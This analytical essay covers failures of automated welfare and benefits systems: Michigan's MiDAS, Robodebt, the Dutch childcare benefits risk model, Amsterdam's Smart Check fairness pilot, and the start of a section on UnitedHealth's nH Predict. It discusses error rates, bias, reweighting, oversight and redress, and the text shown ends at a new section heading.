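After finding a discrepancy, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. The search went back six years, so many of these people no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or telephone to tell them to. If a claimant failed to reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud and the benefits stopped at once. The agency then demanded money in a letter that did not explain the facts behind the finding, and often sent it to the wrong address. Claimants had thirty days to appeal, but the vast majority heard about the finding after the deadline had passed. More than nine in ten calls to the helpline went unanswered. (Gilman takes this account from a federal appeals court, which relied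 partly on the claimants' own complaint.)

The agency demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000, and some faced more than $187,000. The state collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages. Some claimants lost their homes and some attempted suicide. Gilman gives two incompatible figures for bankruptcies, more than 1,000 and more than 11,000, from different sources. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

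Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale in its Robodebt scheme, which Gilman groups with the Michigan and Dutch failures. From 2015, the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year, and demanded repayment where the result exceeded the income they had reported. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. More than 400,000 people received unlawful demands. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme.

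### What the 93 percent error rate covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. The Guardian reported that the figure came from the agency's own review of 22,427 automated findings. A federal appeals court later attributed the review to Michigan's Auditor General, which would make it an independent audit, but Gilman also describes it as the agency's work. The state auditor did publish findings on MiDAS in 2016. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the auditor found that only 8 percent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal.

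The agency finished a much larger review in August 2017. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed, and separates the findings the computer made alone from those it passed to an investigator.

| Review | Cases covered | Share of fraud findings that failed |
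|---|---|---|
| State auditor, 2016 | Findings that claimants appealed | 92% |
| Agency, 2016 | 22,427 computer-only findings | 93% |
| Agency, 2017 | 40,195 computer-only findings without an appeal | 85% |
| Agency, 2017 | 22,589 findings that also went to an investigator, without an appeal | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70 percent. This rate is lower than the first review's 93 percent, but it represents more people.

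Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, the agency decided that the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, it found that the wages came from weeks outside the claim, as in the averaging example. MiDAS could not distinguish lies from honest mistakes, although the consequences for claimants differ. Someone who fills in a form wrongly has to return the overpayment, while someone who commits fraud also faces the penalties and a record that can put off employers.

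The percentages measure how reliable the accusations were, not what share of honest claimants MiDAS accused. In the 2017 review, only 15 percent of the computer-only findings held up, far below the 83 percent that the hypothetical welfare agency needed before stopping a benefit.

The last row of the table shows that human decisions also contributed to the failures of MiDAS. Investigators handled more than a third of these cases. Their findings were overturned on review about half as often as the computer's, which suggests that they caught many errors, though the agency did not assign cases to them at random and may have sent them the more suspicious ones. Even so, more than two in five of the accusations that investigators approved were overturned.

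### The Dutch risk model and the officials who used it

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of their childcare costs from the state, which covers up to 96 percent for the poorest families and a third for the richest. The state pays in advance and settles the final amount later, so some parents have to return money even when nobody has done anything wrong.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a risk classification model to pick out applications that might contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, largely from the findings of the Dutch data protection authority. The developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model checked each application against several dozen weighted risk factors and added up the points for those it met to produce a risk score. A self-learning component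 could change how the model worked without a programmer's instruction. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review.

One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That argument is hard to follow, because lacking Dutch citizenship raised a person's score even though the model didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities.

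The official who opened a flagged file could see that the model had selected it but not why. A high score might have resulted from a real inconsistency in the paperwork, or partly from the applicant's nationality. Since the official could not check the reason for the suspicion, it was natural to search the file for something wrong, and under the rules of the time almost any fault was enough to justify acting against the applicant.

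### What the model caused and what the law caused

The Dutch tax authority could reclaim all the benefits a family had received and stop future payments if the contract with the childcare provider was missing a signature, or if a parent paid their own share of the costs late or incompletely. If a mother received €12,000 in a year and underpaid her share by €300, the authority could demand the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

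A second rule then made the debt unpayable. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000 in total or had received more than €10,000 in a year, it automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking for either. Parents with this record could not pay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, a single parent with two children and a full-time minimum-wage job could receive more than €3,000 in one month, enough to put her over the limit. The authority had chosen the €3,000 figure to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster. Poorer families owed the most because the state had covered more of their childcare costs.

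The software was involved in only some of the steps that led to a family's ruin.

| Step | What decided it |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to check | The model's score, which was higher for people without Dutch citizenship |
| Stopping payments during the check | The tax authority's practice for anyone the model selected |
| Labelling a parent a fraudster | An official, who could do so however small the error |
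| Demanding the whole benefit back | A strict reading of the law, which the courts accepted |
| Refusing payment in instalments | An internal rule based on the amount of money |
| Refusing to say what was wrong | The tax authority's practice |

If the Dutch tax authority had chosen the same number of parents by lottery, foreign parents would have made up a smaller share of them, but each family would still have lost just as much money over a missing signature. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only genuine overpayments, it would still have discriminated against foreign parents by checking them more than others, but far fewer families would have lost their homes. Amnesty International likewise calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

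This also limits what a better model could have achieved. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, argues that a system can be statistically fair and still predatory if the policy behind it is punitive. A government can remove nationality from a model and balance its error rates, as Amsterdam later tried with its Smart Check model, without changing what happens to the people the model flags.

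Some of the discrimination also came from officials' own decisions. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. They also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to be suspected of fraud. Investigations like the Ghanaian one would raise that ratio even without the model.

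The Dutch tax authority also had to show that it recovered enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a financial reason not to examine its results too closely. Michigan's agency had a similar incentive.

### The argument from individual circumstances

David Cabo directs Civio, a Spanish organisation that investigates automated welfare decisions. He argues in the European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe* that people should make welfare decisions because they are better at understanding "someone's complex life situation". A claimant's entitlement, and especially her guilt, can depend on facts that are not in the database, such as why she left a form unsigned. A person can ask her and make sense of the answer, which a computer that only compares records cannot do.

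The Michigan case supports the first two steps. Most of the reversals involved people who had made honest mistakes, and finding that out requires some attention to the person. Since August 2015, staff in Michigan have decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information.

Some similar-looking errors, however, come from faulty software. Civio found that BOSCO, the program that decides who receives Spanish energy subsidies, rejected some people on widow's pensions who met the income requirement. A competent official would have approved them, and a correct program would have too. The argument from individual circumstances applies only where the rules require judgement about the person.

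The Dutch case poses a greater problem for the argument, because officials did look at individual files. They could use their judgement, but mostly in deciding whether to call someone a fraudster. Once they had found an error, the rules left little or no room to fit the consequences to the family's situation. An official who knew that a mother had simply forgotten to sign a form could not reduce her debt for that reason. American judges, by contrast, could act on their view that young offenders deserve leniency, because sentencing law gave them a range of sentences to choose from.

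The officials also lacked the information they needed to judge cases. The model's output came without reasons, and the authority consistently refused to tell parents which information it considered false or which evidence was missing, so parents could not supply an explanation that might have changed an official's mind. The authority also had what a later parliamentary inquiry called a "basic attitude of mistrust", based on an assumption that 80 percent of recipients were fraudsters, and an official who started from that assumption would take a missing signature as confirmation of fraud.

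The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but its conclusion should set stricter conditions for human oversight. Putting a person in charge of the decision helps only if she can learn why the system flagged the claimant, hear the claimant's side and choose a response proportionate to the fault, and Dutch officials could do very little of this.

The officials' involvement also deprived parents of a legal protection. Amnesty International explains that under European data protection law, people can demand meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision, but not of one in which an official takes part. Parents with high scores therefore lost this right when they needed it, because an official had looked at their file. The right still applied to parents with low scores, who had no use for it because the computer had approved their applications.

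Human decision-makers also make many mistakes that someone else has to correct. In the twelve months to September 2016, after Michigan's staff had taken over fraud findings, administrative judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of all the cases they heard. That figure overstates how often the staff were wrong, because it includes disputes unrelated to fraud and because people tend to appeal when they have a good case.

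Reviewers in the British benefits system get even less information about the score, apparently with better results. The campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People spent three years investigating an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to score claims for fraud risk. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers do not see the score. They receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases, and a person appears to make every decision about a claim.

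Hiding a score from caseworkers is very different from withholding the reasons for it. Dutch officials knew that every file they were given had scored badly, so selection itself amounted to an accusation. British caseworkers receive a random mixture of high-scoring and low-scoring claims without seeing the scores, so they can infer nothing from receiving a case and cannot defer to its score. This removes one source of the automation bias that experiments have measured elsewhere. The mixture also lets the department compare how often high-scoring and low-scoring claims turn out to be wrong.

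Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not making decisions that led to unfair investigations of disabled people. The finding depends on what the DWP disclosed and covers only one algorithm. Foxglove suspects that the department uses others that do treat disabled people unfairly.

### How the failures came to light

In Michigan, claimants and their lawyers were the first to notice the problem. Legal aid offices received a flood of calls soon after MiDAS started. Administrative judges also saw the problem, and one wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Agency managers complained about such judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who pressured those seen as too critical. By 2014 there were enough of these cases to show the agency that something was badly wrong, but it carried on until August 2015.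 By then it faced a federal class action, pressure from the federal government and intense press coverage.

That was 22 months after MiDAS began deciding cases alone. Later, in April 2016, the auditor reported that the agency had failed to give people proper notice of fraud accusations in 2014, which had prevented them from appealing in time. The agency conducted its reviews only after Congressman Sander Levin and other federal officials had raised concerns.

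Redress took much longer. In 2017 the state settled one lawsuit by promising human review of every fraud allegation, and passed a law requiring the same. It also refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people that year. Accused claimants received $20 million in another class action settlement, which Bridge Michigan dates to the autumn of 2022 and Gilman to 2024. Two contractors that had worked on MiDAS paid $120,000 and $60,000, while a court dismissed the claims against state officials. In April 2025, a further $55 million settlement for people who had to repay money before their appeals ended was still awaiting final approval. Claimants have since accused the state of breaking its 2017 promises.

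The Dutch failure took longer to uncover, partly because the tax authority hid it. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious debt. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. The government ignored the report, which was not binding. The scandal reached the public in 2018. In April 2019, the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* asked the ombudsman about the use of nationality, but he had been unable to establish the facts.

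The data protection authority had stronger powers, including issuing binding opinions. Parents approached it in 2017, but it opened its investigation only in 2019, and it says the tax authority repeatedly misled it. In July 2020, when the model was seven years old, it concluded that the processing of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018.

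The data protection authority later fined the tax authority twice. The first fine, €2.75 million in 2021, concerned dual nationality. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the data protection authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination. The second, in April 2022, was for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports a fine of €3.7 million for a list of 270,000 people, or about €14 per person. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), lists breaches of the rules on accuracy, security and how long an organisation may keep data. Since taxpayers ultimately fund a tax authority, it is doubtful that either fine was much of a deterrent.

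The most dramatic result came from the Dutch parliament, which set up an inquiry in July 2020. The inquiry reported an "unprecedented injustice" that December, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The national human rights institute opened its own investigation only after this report, despite years of complaints. Amnesty International's study of the model followed in October 2021 and relied heavily on the official bodies' findings.

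Dutch courts could act quickly when the public knew about a system. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague prohibited the use of SyRI, a different fraud-prediction system, because it violated human rights. The government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The childcare parents could hardly have brought a similar case against the risk model while the government kept the model's workings secret.

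Lawsuits can also show why such systems fail. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 US federal and state court dockets in which claimants contested algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment or food assistance. The study attributes unlawful outcomes to failures in translating legal requirements into code, caused by flawed data, bad design choices or limits that the system cannot overcome. MiDAS had all three problems. The agency transferred records badly, chose to average wages and treat claimants' silence as guilt, and relied on the system to detect intent from payroll figures.

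Gules-Guctas concludes that these failures are a problem of governance and recommends coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of repairs after failures occur. The sample includes only disputes that reached a court, which are unlikely to be typical because they exclude people who gave up or never learned that a computer had assessed them. Gules-Guctas's earlier thesis, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), finds that redress depends on claimants' persistence and on whether they can argue that the state denied them due process.

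### Dutch compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000, a refund of the money the state wrongly reclaimed, and help with debts. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government statement from February, announced that every parent had received an assessment, though about 7,400 were contesting theirs at the time.

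Compensating parents for larger losses, such as a house or a job, is harder. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reported in March that about 19,000 parents had applied for this compensation and 3,300 had received it. About 9,000 were waiting for a committee that calculates each family's actual losses and would have needed another fifteen years to reach them all. The government therefore asked them to switch to faster schemes that pay standard amounts instead of fully assessing individual circumstances, which officials had ignored during the scandal.

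Even the faster schemes are behind schedule. In September, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that the foundation running one of them was settling about 300 claims a month but needed to settle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reported that the cabinet sent parliament a bill in October that clarifies the steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities.

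The compensation scheme has apparently also made large errors, this time in claimants' favour. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*. Seven sources who had worked closely on the assessments told *NRC* that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. If they are right, nearly half of the recognised victims were false positives, at a cost of at least €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back. A generous standard of proof is defensible, because turning away a real victim a second time would be much worse than overpaying someone else. But the scheme had limited staff, and according to *NRC* the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

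Dutch courts are still working out who counts as a victim. On 25 November 2026, the District Court of The Hague held the state liable for harm to three children of one affected mother. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, published by the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, reports that the tax authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly, and had seized the mother's wages until 2022. She eventually received €197,092, and her children received between €6,000 and €8,000 each under a fixed scheme. The court found that the state should have foreseen the effect on the whole family and had taken too little account of the children's interests. It called the case exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own losses. A week later, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*,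 the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling.

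## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

While the national childcare benefits scandal was unfolding, the city of Amsterdam began building a risk model that it hoped would avoid the same injustice. Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) would pick out the applications for social assistance that deserved a closer look. From 2019 the city followed most of the published advice on responsible AI. It consulted experts, left out sensitive variables, tested for bias and asked benefit recipients for their opinion. The city abandoned the model in November 2023, after a live pilot.

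Outsiders can follow the failure closely because the city gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required trusting the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

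### The city's case for a model

Ordinarily, an Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay an applicant's first payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

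Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first selection. The city set out its reasons in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the website where Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms. It expected the model to choose better than a caseworker, so investigators would bother fewer people who had done nothing wrong. It also expected the model to treat almost all groups more equally and to let staff see which data had produced a flag. Internally, the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

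A flag alone could not make anyone lose their benefits. One enforcement employee would check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third, in a different department, would make the decision. A false positive was therefore much less dangerous than in Michigan, where the computer's finding stopped the payments. But it could still lead to a home visit, which is much worse than a letter asking for documents.

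The city's best argument for the model came from testing its own caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, so rejecting the model because it was biased meant keeping a process that was also biased.

### Fifteen variables and 3,400 old cases

The model used fifteen variables, including an applicant's earlier benefits, total assets and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so that staff could see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

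The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) traces many biases to a model's use of sensitive information such as age or gender. Removing that information may not be enough, because the remaining variables can still be correlated with it.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations by city employees, so any prejudice those employees had could enter the model as though it were a fact about applicants. The city also admitted that labelling a case "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective.

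The training data also had an unrealistic mix of cases. More than half carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits. If 7 percent is close to the true base rate, and the scores were calibrated on training data in which half the cases were positive, Elkan's formula for a changed base rate converts a score of 0.56 to a real probability of about 9 percent.

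The city also had to choose among measures of fairness that conflict with one another. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

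The model looks harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, and harder on foreigners by the other three. The city chose to equalise the last measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Even that measure can hide a disadvantage. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, against 26 percent for a Dutch one, because the same number of wrong flags per 100 applicants would have been spread over fewer people.

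### How the bias came back in reverse

In May 2022, the developers ran the first version of the model on nearly a year of real applications. Investigators then rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

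The developers responded by changing how much each old case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave those with a non-Western nationality less weight and those with a Western nationality more. They did the opposite among those who had not deserved it. In the reweighted data, non-Western nationality and variables correlated with it were less strongly associated with deserving investigation.

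This worked on the old applications. The false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals became almost equal, and internal tests suggested the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

However, the correction substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse after the reweighting. The city missed this because it had not checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem. He argued that a model balanced between migrants and everyone else could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

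In the spring and summer of 2023, the city put nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences.

| Who or what selected the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, old applications | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Men, with little difference by nationality |
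| Reweighted model, pilot | Women (by 22 percent), Dutch nationals |

The journalists also found that the model sent more people for investigation than before, although the aim was to send fewer, and that it was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The City of Amsterdam's summary is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because accounts of the pilot conflict. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, which would leave nothing to compare it with, but according to the joint article, a person reviewed the same applications.

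Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low, which fits the calculation above and would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

### Why a correction can stop working

Reweighting balances a model's errors among the people in the old data, but the errors can become unbalanced even if the model doesn't change. In this invented example, the first model flags everyone who moves house often. The corrected model flags only the half of frequent movers who have claimed before, but it also flags everyone whose assets are hard to value. The table shows how many people each model wrongly flags.

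| Wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First model, past applicants | 200 movers | 100 movers |
| Corrected model, past applicants | 100 movers + 40 with unclear assets = 140 | 50 movers + 90 with unclear assets = 140 |
| Corrected model, later applicants | 60 movers + 40 with unclear assets = 100 | 50 movers + 130 with unclear assets = 180 |

Among the later applicants, group A has fewer blameless frequent movers (120 instead of 200). Group B has more blameless people with unclear assets, perhaps because a recession has put small business owners out of work. The model now wrongly flags 80 percent more people in group B than in group A. Its developers could reweight again, but they would be fitting the correction to people who have already applied.

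Chance may also have affected the results in Amsterdam. Suppose that 800 women and 800 men applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 79 of the women and 65 of the men (these numbers are also invented). That is 22 percent more women than men, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Similarly, a correction fitted to a modest number of old cases may be correcting for differences that arose by chance.

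More data would have helped. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model. But a longer pilot would have exposed more real applicants to a model the city already suspected was biased.

### The decision to stop

Early in November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city end the project, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition of going ahead, and it could not be certain of doing so. It estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

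Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it was also "a decision to go back to the analog process", in which the city had measured biases. The city had required the model to be free of discrimination but never required the same of its caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by 2025.

Stopping still seems defensible, because a new system should have to show some advantage over the old one, and the pilot's results were too uncertain to show one. The decision would have been easier to defend if the city had then worked as hard to reduce its caseworkers' errors as it had to reduce the model's.

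### The argument from legitimacy

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to fifteen benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, long before the pilot, it advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

Better design could address some of the Council's complaints. When it objected to the use of age, the developers removed that variable. But equal error rates would not have addressed two other objections. The Council considered the whole approach disproportionate because, it wrote, only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, yet the city would process the personal data of everyone who applied. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

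Welfare applicants in Amsterdam cannot apply to another city instead, so they have to accept whatever method Amsterdam uses to decide whom to suspect. Choosing that method involves value judgments that data cannot settle, such as the decision to correct the model for nationality but not for sex. The argument from legitimacy is that someone with the authority to make those judgments for the city's residents should therefore approve them.

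Amsterdam's officials and data scientists did most of this work themselves. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, saw that the council was "being informed" and had no vote. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project, but none of them represented the people the model would score.

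De Koning doubts that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. A more serious objection is that caseworkers' suspicions have no democratic mandate either. Caseworkers already read every application, so the Council's point about proportionality partly applies to them too. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing Council member, readily accepts that the old process was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living, the burden of paperwork and its distrust of recipients.

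It is also doubtful that fifteen advisers should be able to overrule an elected government on how it checks claims for public money. The argument is therefore a weak case for giving recipients a veto, but a much better one for requiring elected politicians to vote before a system goes live, after receiving the recipients' advice. Amsterdam's politicians did make the final decision, but only after the pilot had affected real applicants.

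The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents Smart Check as an example of participation, in which the Council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". This description is generous, because the Council advised the city to stop, and the city took twenty months to follow that advice.

### Who should speak for benefit recipients

Officials might reply that they can take recipients' interests into account without including recipients in the discussion. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies, with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain, that tested how well people can do this.

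In the first two studies, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that would decide a benefit claim some weeks sooner but wrongly reject more people. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some gave their own view, and others answered as they thought a member of the other group would.

Benefit recipients were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' willingness by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, even though British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. American recipients underestimated non-recipients' willingness by 4.8 points, while British recipients' guesses were close to correct. Telling British participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to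 a public servant did not significantly change their preferences.

The third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, suggests one reason for the disagreement. Recipients and non-recipients cared about accuracy to a similar degree, but recipients gave speed only about half as much weight as non-recipients did. An agency that offers faster decisions in return for a few more errors may overestimate how much recipients value speed.

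These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, and the questions were hypothetical. They also concerned AI that decides claims outright, whereas Smart Check only selected applications for investigation. Still, the surveys are a reason to put current recipients on any board that reviews welfare AI, because well-meaning outsiders are likely to overestimate what recipients will accept. Former recipients may be an imperfect substitute. In the British study, Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-recipients guessed better if they had once claimed other benefits or knew a current claimant. A board also needs technical experts, or access to them, because de Zwart and the journalists had to point out who might lose from the reweighting.

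Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024). A year later, the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor advisory council with six to twelve members. The city's executive appoints the members and must consider their advice if it arrives on time, but does not have to follow it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, so that other people get a turn.

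At first, only recipients and representatives of their organisations could be members. In October 2025, the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot wijziging* (2025) opened the new council to former recipients and experts, and reserved at least six seats for recipients or their organisations. Because an organisation can send someone who does not receive benefits, the city could fill all six seats without appointing a current recipient.

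## AI reviews of medical coverage in Medicare

Smart Check would only have selected which applications to investigate. American health insurers use software much more directly in deciding whether to pay for a patient's care.

Before providing many treatments, American doctors have to ask the patient's insurer to agree to pay, a step called prior authorisation. Insurers defend it as a check on expensive care that does patients little good. Medicare, the federal programme for people who are 65 or over or disabled, has two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and has seldom required prior authorisation. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run plans under government contract and routinely require it. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026) counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024.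 HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, puts the number for traditional Medicare in 2023 at under 400,000.

A false positive here means that a reviewer rejects necessary care as unnecessary. Even if the insurer pays months later, the patient has still missed the rehabilitation she needed. A false negative means that the reviewer approves unnecessary care, which wastes money and may expose the patient to a procedure she didn't need.

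### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, reviews the care that Medicare Advantage patients receive after leaving hospital. Many of them go to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days she will stay. It also forecasts how much function she will regain, how much therapy she will have and where she will go next.

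UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how it decides whether to keep covering a patient's stay. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, deal with patients and facilities. Coordinators may approve more days but may not refuse them. If they can't tell whether a stay is still necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. According to UnitedHealth, only these physicians deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the nH Predict tool. The company describes the tool as a planning aid that gives staff time to arrange home care or safety equipment.

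According to the same filing, coordinators use the forecast to help decide when to review a stay, but they choose the final date. A forecast could therefore affect coverage without appearing in any decision. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but nH Predict forecasts a 16-day stay for one and a 24-day stay for the other. If the coordinators follow the forecasts, the first patient faces a review, and a possible denial, eight days earlier.

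How long similar patients stayed may also differ from how long this patient needs to stay. If the forecast is a median, half of similar patients would be expected to stay longer. Some earlier stays may have ended because an insurer stopped paying.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. No court has ruled on this allegation. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day forecast would leave less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, she could let one patient stay five days longer as long as others left a combined five days early. Either version would put pressure on the people who decide which cases go to a physician.

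### The Lokken lawsuit

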